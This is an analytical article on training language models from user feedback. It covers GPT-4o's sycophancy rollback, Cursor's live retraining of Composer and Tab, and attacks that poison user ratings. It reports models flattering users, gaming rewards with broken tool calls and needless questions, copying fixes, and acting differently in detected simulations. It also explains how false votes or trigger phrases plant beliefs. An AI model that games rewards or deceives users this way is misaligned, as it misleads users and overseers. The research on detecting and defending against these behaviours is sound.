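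The two lines of research are also compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training on rewards can only change how often a model gives replies it already sometimes gives, so it can't amplify flattery in a model that never flatters. Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that earlier training creates the habit, which approval can then strengthen. It is less clear that the habit exists before a model has seen any example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early evidence of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text didn't replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

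### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version through offline tests, which used a fixed set of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such tests but hadn't finished them, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

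The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns, so it was largely checking the model against the same kind of approval it had just trained the model to win. If the share of flattering answers in the example rises from 20% to 55%, the average thumbs score rises from 0.56 to about 0.67, while the average primary score falls from 0.72 to 0.58. An A/B test that measures only thumbs would show an improvement, however many users took part.

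Meta's A/B test on its AI characters exposed a misleading reward score because it measured how much people used the chat instead of which reply annotators preferred. Usage figures didn't help OpenAI catch its model's flattery, which had apparently increased both usage and users' preference for the replies. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. An average across users could also hide a model that flattered only those who were easiest to mislead.

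People liked HH in the test but complained loudly about it after the release, possibly because a thumbs-up applies to a single reply. A compliment that is pleasant at first may become annoying when repeated, and OpenAI said that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained may also have been unusual, but even if most users were happy with HH, its praise for bad ideas would still have been inaccurate.

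OpenAI also had experienced staff try out each new version, a step it called a "vibe check". OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. That discussion may have taken place outside the formal tests. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from people who knew the model well but released it because users in the A/B test liked it.

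The company later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considered trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake. The testers' judgment was valuable here because it didn't depend on users' approval. But one episode can't show how often such unease is justified, and a company that delayed every update its staff felt vaguely unsure about would also delay some good ones.

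### What the rollback restored

OpenAI could undo the update quickly because it had kept the previous checkpoint. The new system prompt was even quicker to deploy, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts have less effect than changes in training.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. They report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, didn't arrive until August.

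This is a common problem with restoring a whole model. Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes everything the model has learned since, so engineers can't remove a bad habit and keep an improvement in mathematics from the same period. If the habit developed gradually over several updates, there may be no version with the newer abilities but without the habit.

### Promised changes and later tests

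In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to change both how it trains models and how it decides to release them:

- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and train models explicitly to avoid sycophancy.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its A/B tests.
- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good.
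- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had a grader score replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar repair, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the earlier example with a thumbs weight of 0.8, the right penalty would be 0.16. It would lower the flattering answer's reward from 0.72 to 0.56, the same as the honest answer's, so flattery would stay at the original 20%. Reducing flattery below 20% would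 take a larger penalty.

Such a penalty requires a grader that can detect flattery and recognise when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that any real detector makes errors, which a model may learn to exploit during training. The model could, for instance, stop praising people openly but leave out the main objection to their plan.

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The figures from real users are stronger evidence, because OpenAI didn't choose the prompts. But both results depend on how OpenAI defines and grades sycophancy. If it used the same grader for training and testing, the test would miss any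 kind of flattery that the model had learned to use without the grader detecting it.

In May 2025, OpenAI was researching a related problem, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but this research wasn't yet part of its release process. By the release of GPT-5.1, its standard safety tests covered emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on both from long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Such conversations can reveal problems that build up over many messages, which ratings of single replies may miss.

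OpenAI still learns from its users' approval. It later wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it gave no details in that statement. The system that chooses which GPT-5 model answers each message learned partly from how often users preferred the replies and partly from measured correctness. The company also had commercial reasons to keep users happy. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

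The GPT-6 Astra system card also describes using feedback to test a model's accuracy rather than to reward it for being liked. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' replies, then tested whether the new model repeated those errors or made others.

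## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

By March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, was replacing its coding model, Composer, with a retrained version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained how the company retrains the model on the reactions of the programmers who use it. They also described two ways the model had learned to protect its score without doing better work.

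### The five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code. It learns most of this from simulated coding tasks, but a simulation imitates a computer much better than it imitates the person giving the instructions. Live training removes that problem because the users are real. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions into reward signals.
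2. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward.
3. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward formula. Federico Cassano, who led the research on the next version, Composer 2, said the company looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output. He said this in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from May 2026.

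Cursor reported these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor doesn't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the trial. It also doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of replies drew a dissatisfied follow-up before the change, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%.

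A kept edit is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to work with the code. But the share of edits that users keep can rise without any edit getting better. Suppose users keep 90% of the model's edits on 800 easy requests and 40% on 200 hard ones, which is 80% overall. If the model stops making edits on the hard requests, the share rises to 90%, but users lose 80 edits they would have kept.

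### Fresh data and large batches

The training method, called policy gradient, relies on the model's behaviour varying from one reply to the next. It makes replies that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. The calculation is valid only for the version of the model that wrote the replies. Suppose users dislike a checkpoint's long explanations, so training shortens them. If the next update reuses those reactions, it shortens the explanations again, even if they are now too short. Only reactions to the new checkpoint can reveal that. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that training on another version's data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

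Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor needs that much data because individual reactions are noisy. If users accept half of a model's edits, the rate measured over 100 edits can easily be off by ten percentage points. Over a million edits, the error is about a tenth of a point, which is small enough for Cursor to detect the slight improvement one update might bring.

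Live requests are also harder to learn from than simulated ones. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can compare good and bad attempts. A user's request normally gets one attempt. If it fails, the model may have performed badly or the task may have been hard, and only averaging over many requests can separate the two. Cassano added that a model must already be good before live training can start, since people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

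Large batches don't help if the reward has a loophole, because the model then only learns to use it more reliably.

### Broken tool calls

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job properly, can be as simple as copying an answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another AI model, describes coding agents that find and copy the published fix for a bug instead of working out the repair. The copied fix passes the tests, so the agent gets the full reward.

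Composer's first reward hack involved tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a dropped example could not earn a negative reward.

An illustration with invented rewards shows why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding, a valid attempt is worth on average

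*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

A discarded call is worth 0, so breaking the call pays whenever *p* is below one half.

| Chance of success | Valid attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, this removes the gain from making a broken call, because even an attempt with a 10% chance of success is now better.

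The model could learn to break its calls without planning to, although Cursor describes the behavior as deliberate. When the model usually fails at a task, training makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities of all its possible outputs must add up to 100%, so some other output becomes more likely. That can be a broken call, even if the training data contains none, as long as the model already produces one occasionally.

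The loophole can be wider than the table suggests. Many training methods reward an attempt for scoring above the average rather than above zero. Cursor hasn't said how its live training handles this, but suppose it used a single average for all requests, and the model succeeded 90% of the time on the easiest third, 70% on the middle third and 40% on the hardest third. The average would be 67%, so on the hardest third the model would do better by breaking the call than by attempting the task. Once those requests disappeared from the data, the average would rise to 80%, and the same would be true of the middle third. Comparing several attempts at the same task would avoid this, but in live use the model makes only one attempt per request.

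### What a pipeline throws away

Discarding an example gives the behaviour in it a reward of zero. If the model would otherwise probably be penalised, it can score better by behaving in a way that gets the example discarded.

Some developers also leave out any attempt that exceeds the maximum length, since it never reached an answer they could grade. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) cites one earlier study that found this made outputs grow too quickly and another that found it helped on short and medium-length problems. Penalizing wrong answers but not attempts that run out of space gives the model an incentive to keep writing. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving these attempts out, so it kept them.

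Discarding data can also lose useful lessons. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a coding agent on 125,528 records of senior engineers working with an assistant. An AI judge read each follow-up message and labelled the preceding work as approved, rejected or neutral. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate the recorded work and varied how much weight the rejected parts received.

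| Weight on rejected work | Average score on three coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as the rest) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected work was worse than imitating it in full. One likely reason is that an engineer may reject a result after the assistant has taken many sound steps, such as finding the right file or running the right test. The scores don't rise steadily with the weight given to rejected work, so the exact best weight may not carry over to other models. Another method trained the model to make rejected work less likely and did better than imitation on all five benchmarks. On one built from the company's own software work, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

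### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second reward hack was harder to repair. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The reward did nothing to discourage these questions as they became more common, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

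Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, as it had with broken calls, because some requests are ambiguous. It doesn't say what it changed instead. One possibility is to give each question a small penalty. With the same invented rewards, asking a question worth 0 scores higher on average than attempting the edit when the edit has less than a 50% chance of success. If the question is worth −0.5, that threshold drops to 25%. The developer can therefore use the penalty to choose how unsure the model should be before it asks.

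Tab uses a zero reward on purpose. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance is worth

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when the chance is below 25%. Here silence is what the developers want, because a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer.

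The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Composer's questions would have been equally harmless if they had replaced only unwanted edits.

### Whether users expose cheating

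Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to get something done will object, which turns each attempted hack into a bug report.

The first half of this argument has good support. *The Verification Horizon* also describes training a coding agent with automated tests as the reward. The pass rate could stay high even while honest solutions became rarer. By the end, 28.6% of attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but showed signs of cheating, such as looking up the original fix. Simulations can also mislead because, according to Cassano, models sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and behave differently there.

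The evidence that users expose the cheating is weaker. Cursor learned through monitoring, not complaints, that Composer was making fewer edits, and it doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. A single clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who receives it, so the problem appears only when somebody counts questions and edits across many users. A benchmark might have caught this hack sooner, because a model that asks a question instead of fixing the bug fails the test. The regression tests didn't prevent the fall in edits, although Cursor doesn't say whether they detected it. A test that looks for a large drop at each release can miss a slow decline.

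Cursor also writes that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, but both hacks occurred because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users may also not object to a behaviour they enjoy, as OpenAI's update showed. Live use helps reveal hacks that cause obvious failures, and it provides records in which a monitor can find the others.

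Automated monitors can do much of the checking for cheating. In the Qwen Team's experiment, a second program inspected the agent's commands, web visits and edits during training, and lowered the reward when it found signs of cheating. Attempts that cheated and passed fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while attempts that passed without any sign of cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures rely on the same monitor to identify cheating, so any trick it missed was counted as honest work. To reduce that problem, the researchers had an AI reviewer examine new samples throughout training and add recurring tricks to the monitor's list.

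Cursor monitors the model for odd habits as well as lost edits. While training Composer 2 in simulations, the company saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor occasionally added new rewards to correct such habits. The model may learn to exploit each new reward too, so the monitoring has to continue.

### Targeted text feedback

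A reward for a whole session gives little information about which step went wrong. Suppose a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then finishes the job with hundreds of valid calls. The session earns a good reward, and the one mistake barely affects it. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a more precise method.

With targeted text feedback, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. If the model chose an unavailable tool 30% of the time without the hint and 2% with it, training would move the 30% towards 2%. The aim is for the model to behave without the hint as it does with it. This training applies only to the step where the mistake occurred, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole session.

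*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* makes a similar comparison, but uses the user's next message instead of a written hint like Cursor's. A written hint avoids the risk of misreading the user, as long as the developer knows what the mistake was and what the model should have done. Cursor applied the method to coding style, communication and tool calls, but published no comparison with a version trained without it.

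The method also doesn't stop reward hacking elsewhere in training. On one simulated task, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. On another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Monitoring tools found both hacks, which no user could have reported because the simulated tasks had no users.

### Other systems that train on the next reply

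*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrains a personal agent with both scores and hints while people use it. A judging model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the agent's last reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a hint.

In one experiment, a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher shared a small model. It took an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row. Hints carry more information than scores, but many messages don't contain one. The simulated student wanted homework help that didn't look AI-written, and the agent learned this in about 12 sessions. That counted as a success in the experiment, though a real teacher would probably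 disagree.

Fast learning also makes a model easier to steer. In one test in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 exchanges, for example from short, casual answers to detailed, professional ones, and the model soon adapted. This is useful when a person changes their mind, but the paper warns that the method alone cannot distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

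## False ratings from a few users

Some users mislead a chatbot on purpose, and training on their ratings can affect the answers other users get. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a person who could only write to a model and vote on its replies could make the retrained model more likely to choose a false claim over a true one.

### How a vote spreads a false claim

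Users can vote only on what the model has written, so an attacker cannot give the developer a false sentence already marked as approved. However, an attacker can use a request to get the model to write the false sentence, then upvote it. In the log, this vote looks like any other approval.

Preference tuning then carries the sentence into other conversations. Hilel and colleagues used a method called KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated reply it tries to reduce

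loss = 1 − σ( *f* × β × [ ln( P<sub>new</sub>(reply) / P<sub>old</sub>(reply) ) − *z* ] ),

where *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β sets the strength of the training, and *z* measures how far the model has already moved from its original behaviour. A thumbs-up therefore makes the reply more likely than it was before, whether or not it is true. Because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, a sentence that becomes likelier in one conversation can also become likelier in others on the same subject. Developers rely on this when they train on honest feedback, which would otherwise help only with the exact request that prompted it.

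### What an ordinary user achieved

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback and 200 were poisoned, meaning that they approved false statements about two invented animals, the Wag and the Drizzle. They then gave the model questions with one false and one ordinary answer, and checked which answer it assigned a higher probability. They also measured its general ability with a short version of MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects.

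To find an upper limit, they first let the attacker write any reply directly into the training data. They then repeated the experiment with two variants of the attack that used only an ordinary user's access.

| Attacker's access | Chose the false answer (multiple choice) | Repeated the false claim (open questions) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | | 63.2% |
| Prompts and votes only | 51% and 65% | hardly ever | about 60% |
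| Direct access to the data | 97% | 93% | 62.9% |

The middle row is the relevant one for a public chatbot, and it shows a much weaker effect than the last row. A model with no preference between the two answers would choose the false one half the time, so a score of 51% means that the model went from nearly always rejecting the false answer to being about evenly split. A score of 65% is a mild preference for the false answer. Someone who asked this model what a Wag is would probably not have heard the false story.

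The attack also worked on code. The researchers voted for programs that skip a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, up from at most 3%.

General ability barely changed in any of these experiments. A developer who ran only broad tests before a release would see nothing wrong, just as OpenAI's offline tests looked good before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. To detect the attack, the developer would have to test the model on the particular claim the attacker chose, without knowing which claim that was.

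### Whether honest users dilute the false votes

Thousands of honest users can outvote one dishonest user only on claims that they also judge, and the dishonest user can choose a subject that hardly anyone else asks about. For example, ten thousand honest votes on recipes and spreadsheets contain no information about the Wag, so they can't offset false ratings of claims about it.

Hilel and colleagues used false news about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment to test dilution. They varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings and trained 240 models for each combination.

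| Ordinary ratings | False answers with no poisoned ratings | False answers with 1,000 poisoned ratings | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Using five times as many ordinary ratings cut the poisoned share by almost three-quarters but weakened the attack much less. The increase in false answers it caused fell from 58 to 41 percentage points.

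This test probably understated how well honest ratings can counteract false ones. The researchers took the ordinary ratings from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, because it should hardly change the model. Some real users of a large chatbot would ask about Apple and downvote an obviously false headline. Honest ratings should therefore counteract false ones better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

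The number of bad examples can matter more than their share, though the best evidence for this comes from a different kind of attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data with hidden documents that made the models write gibberish after a particular phrase. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

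The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on ratings. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A trigger phrase is ideal for an attacker because no honest document contains it, so no clean data contradicts what the attacker teaches the model. Clean data is also unlikely to contradict a false claim about an obscure subject, but it would contradict one about a famous company. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the attacks Souly and colleagues tried, so a company that keeps retraining its model might gradually remove the effect of a burst of false votes.

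It remains unclear how much of this applies to a commercial chatbot. Hilel and colleagues attacked one small model with a few claims, and in the results described here the poisoned ratings made up about a tenth of the data or more. If a company trained on a million ratings, 200 false ones would be 0.02%. The trigger experiments suggest that so small a share isn't necessarily harmless, but they don't show how a large model would respond to votes. The researchers also note that companies may already filter their feedback in ways they don't disclose.

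### Helpers and trolls at Meta

Meta had encountered dishonest users several years earlier. In August 2022 it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where adults in the United States could talk to it and rate its messages. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it live, which leaves time to inspect the data before training on it.

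By mid-November, Meta had more than 227,000 conversations that users had agreed to share. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) estimated that about 30% of the participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages. The estimate is rough because it depends on an automatic safety filter and a somewhat arbitrary cut-off.

People who abuse a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Paid annotators rated as good 92% of the messages that users liked in ordinary conversations and 81% of those that users liked in adversarial ones. The researchers concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably sincere. Removing everyone who swears at a chatbot would therefore discard many honest ratings and miss polite attackers.

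In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a better way to separate helpers from trolls. They had simulated users each label about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls. In the basic version, trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

The filters needed no trusted labels because they trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. One filter deleted the labels that differed from the predictions, and another deleted all the labels of any user whose labels differed too often. A third did both. The table shows the error rate of a new classifier trained on the remaining data.

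| Method | No trolls | Trolls who give mostly wrong labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Delete exactly the trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

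A person's other ratings help show whether a given rating is false, since trolls tend to give false ratings repeatedly. Deleting both suspicious users and suspicious labels removed most of the damage in the second and third columns, but it was wasteful. When trolls gave mostly wrong labels, only 54% of the deleted data came from trolls.

Every filter made the results worse in the last column. No helper had labelled similar messages correctly, so the classifier had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. The attacker who upvotes claims about the Wag has the same advantage, so a filter that compares users with each other is weakest against the kind of attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

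Xu and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether people would consider a message good. Filtering out distrusted users helped only a little on real ratings from BlenderBot 3.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings without distrusted users | 82.0% |
| Paid annotators' ratings | 88.8% |
| Paid ratings and filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

The paid ratings, about 23,000 of them, did much better than the 94,000 public ones. The comparison somewhat favours the paid ratings, because paid annotators also supplied the correct answers for the test. Meta used both sources, along with safety data, to build BlenderBot 3x. Annotators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3.

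Paid annotators can also explain what went wrong. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) asked them whether a bad reply came from a poor web search, ignoring good search results or something else. Training on these answers worked better than training on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings alone. Someone who wants to spread a false claim might find it harder to give a convincing reason than to press a button.

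### Limiting each user's influence

If the number of false votes matters more than their share, a developer should limit how many votes each person can contribute. Suppose an attack needs 200 votes. If training uses at most five votes per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. A limit set as a share of all votes, such as 0.1%, would protect much less because it would allow one account 1,000 votes out of a million.

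People can get around a cap on votes per account by opening more accounts, so a cap works best where accounts cost money or require identification. It also discards votes from honest people who rate a lot, and they may be the most careful raters.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. The median has this property in simple cases. If five people want a reply length of 100, 120, 150, 180 and 200 words, the average and the median are both 150. The last person can raise the average to 310 by asking for 1,000 words, but the median stays at 150. This protects against exaggeration, but not necessarily against somebody who sincerely wants the model to say something false, because that person has no need to misreport.

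### Deciding whom to trust

Platforms that hire people to label data often check them with questions whose answers are already known. A chatbot company could similarly compare users' votes with those of trusted reviewers on the same replies, and ignore votes from users who often disagree with the reviewers.

A patient attacker can pass this check by voting honestly most of the time. If the developer requires 95% agreement, an attacker can cast one false vote in every 20, so placing 200 false votes takes 4,000 votes. With a cap of 100 votes per account, that again means 40 accounts, each of which must also cast 95 honest votes. The check slows the attack and gives the developer some useful ratings, but it can't rule the attack out.

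Trusted answers are expensive, so researchers have tried to do without them. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the quality of the items and the reliability of the raters together. They add a reliability score to the formula used for reward models, so the probability that rater *s* prefers item A to item B is

σ( β<sub>s</sub> × (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) ),

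where *r* is an item's quality and β<sub>s</sub> is the rater's reliability, between −1 and 1. If A is better by two points, a perfectly reliable rater (β = 1) chooses it 88% of the time. A person who clicks at random (β = 0) chooses it 50% of the time, and one who opposes the truth (β = −1) only 12%. The program alternates between estimating the items' quality from the raters it currently trusts and updating its trust in the raters from the items' estimated quality. It ignores random clickers and can even learn from opponents by reading their votes backwards. In the paper's experiments it outperformed earlier methods, especially when there were many spammers.

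The formula gives the same probabilities if every β and every *r* changes sign. The ratings therefore fit two explanations equally well, either that most people are honest and a few are hostile, or that the few are right and the rest are wrong. The program needs a further assumption to choose between them, usually that most raters are reliable.

### Honest people who disagree

That assumption is dangerous for an honest minority. Suppose the official advice on a medicine has just changed, and 30 pharmacists among 1,000 users downvote an answer that repeats the old advice. They disagree with the majority as consistently as attackers would. A filter based on agreement would discard their votes, and a model that reverses opponents' votes would count them as support for the outdated answer. Misled but honest users would keep their influence if there were enough of them.

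Recent methods often build in this risk. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to annotators it rates as reliable, and assumes that a single true preference lies behind their disagreements, even on controversial or subjective topics. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, removed workers who agreed with the majority label less than 25% of the time. The researchers had good reason to be suspicious, since they had found prolific workers labelling posts without reading them. But most of the posts took neither side, so a worker who marked every post "neither" would have agreed with the majority most of the time and passed the filter.

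*Hail to the Thief* (2025) similarly objects to deleting outliers when several parties train a model together. An unusual contribution isn't necessarily malicious, and early in training the model needs a few unusually good attempts in order to improve.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests judging raters by whether they agree with themselves. A developer could ask the same question again later, reword it or reverse the order of the answers. Someone who changes their choice each time is adding noise, while someone who keeps giving the same unpopular answer probably means it. This protects the pharmacists much better than comparing raters with the majority, but it also protects an attacker who consistently supports a false claim.

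Ignoring all input from the public can also make a system's output worse. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI agents that write reports from web pages, including forum posts that anyone can add to. Removing all user-generated content stopped the poisoning but made the reports worse.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

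Instead of deciding whom to trust, a developer can assume that some labels are wrong and train accordingly. One common approach supposes that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped. If a model predicts that people will upvote a reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing an upvote in the data is then

*q* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

Suppose ε is 10% and the model gives a false claim only a 1% chance of an upvote. If the claim gets an upvote, ordinary training changes the prediction strongly. The tolerant version attributes the vote mostly to error, so its update is only about 7% as strong. When the model is completely unsure whether people will approve, so that *p* is 50%, the update is still 80% as strong as in ordinary training. The method therefore protects what the model already knows well but does little for obscure subjects. It also slows the learning of true but surprising information.

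Noise-tolerant training methods can work well against random mistakes. In *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers on users' positive and negative reactions and studied how well standard methods of this kind worked under different patterns of error. Their approach did much better than training the classifier on its own guesses.

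Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that earlier robust methods mainly address random noise or shifts in the data. They instead studied an attacker who can reverse up to *K* labels in a set of paired answers and chooses the ones that do the most damage. For a simplified kind of model, they can calculate in advance how much each reversal could change training. The possible change is larger when the two answers in a pair are very different. Their defence removes the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to find out which labels are false.

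As a made-up example, suppose an attacker can reverse 50 of 1,000 pairs. Reversing any of the 50 most sensitive pairs has an effect of 2, and reversing any other has an effect of 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average training step by 50 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.10. If the developer removes the 50 sensitive pairs, 950 remain, and the attacker can shift the step by at most 50 × 0.5 / 950, or about 0.03.

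But the sensitive pairs may have contained the most useful information. Under the paper's general bound, removing them could itself shift the step by up to 0.125, so the guaranteed limit on the total error is higher than with no defence. The actual shift is smaller if the remaining pairs contain much the same information. In the paper's experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had focused on the sensitive pairs. A gentler version gives these pairs less weight instead of deleting them.

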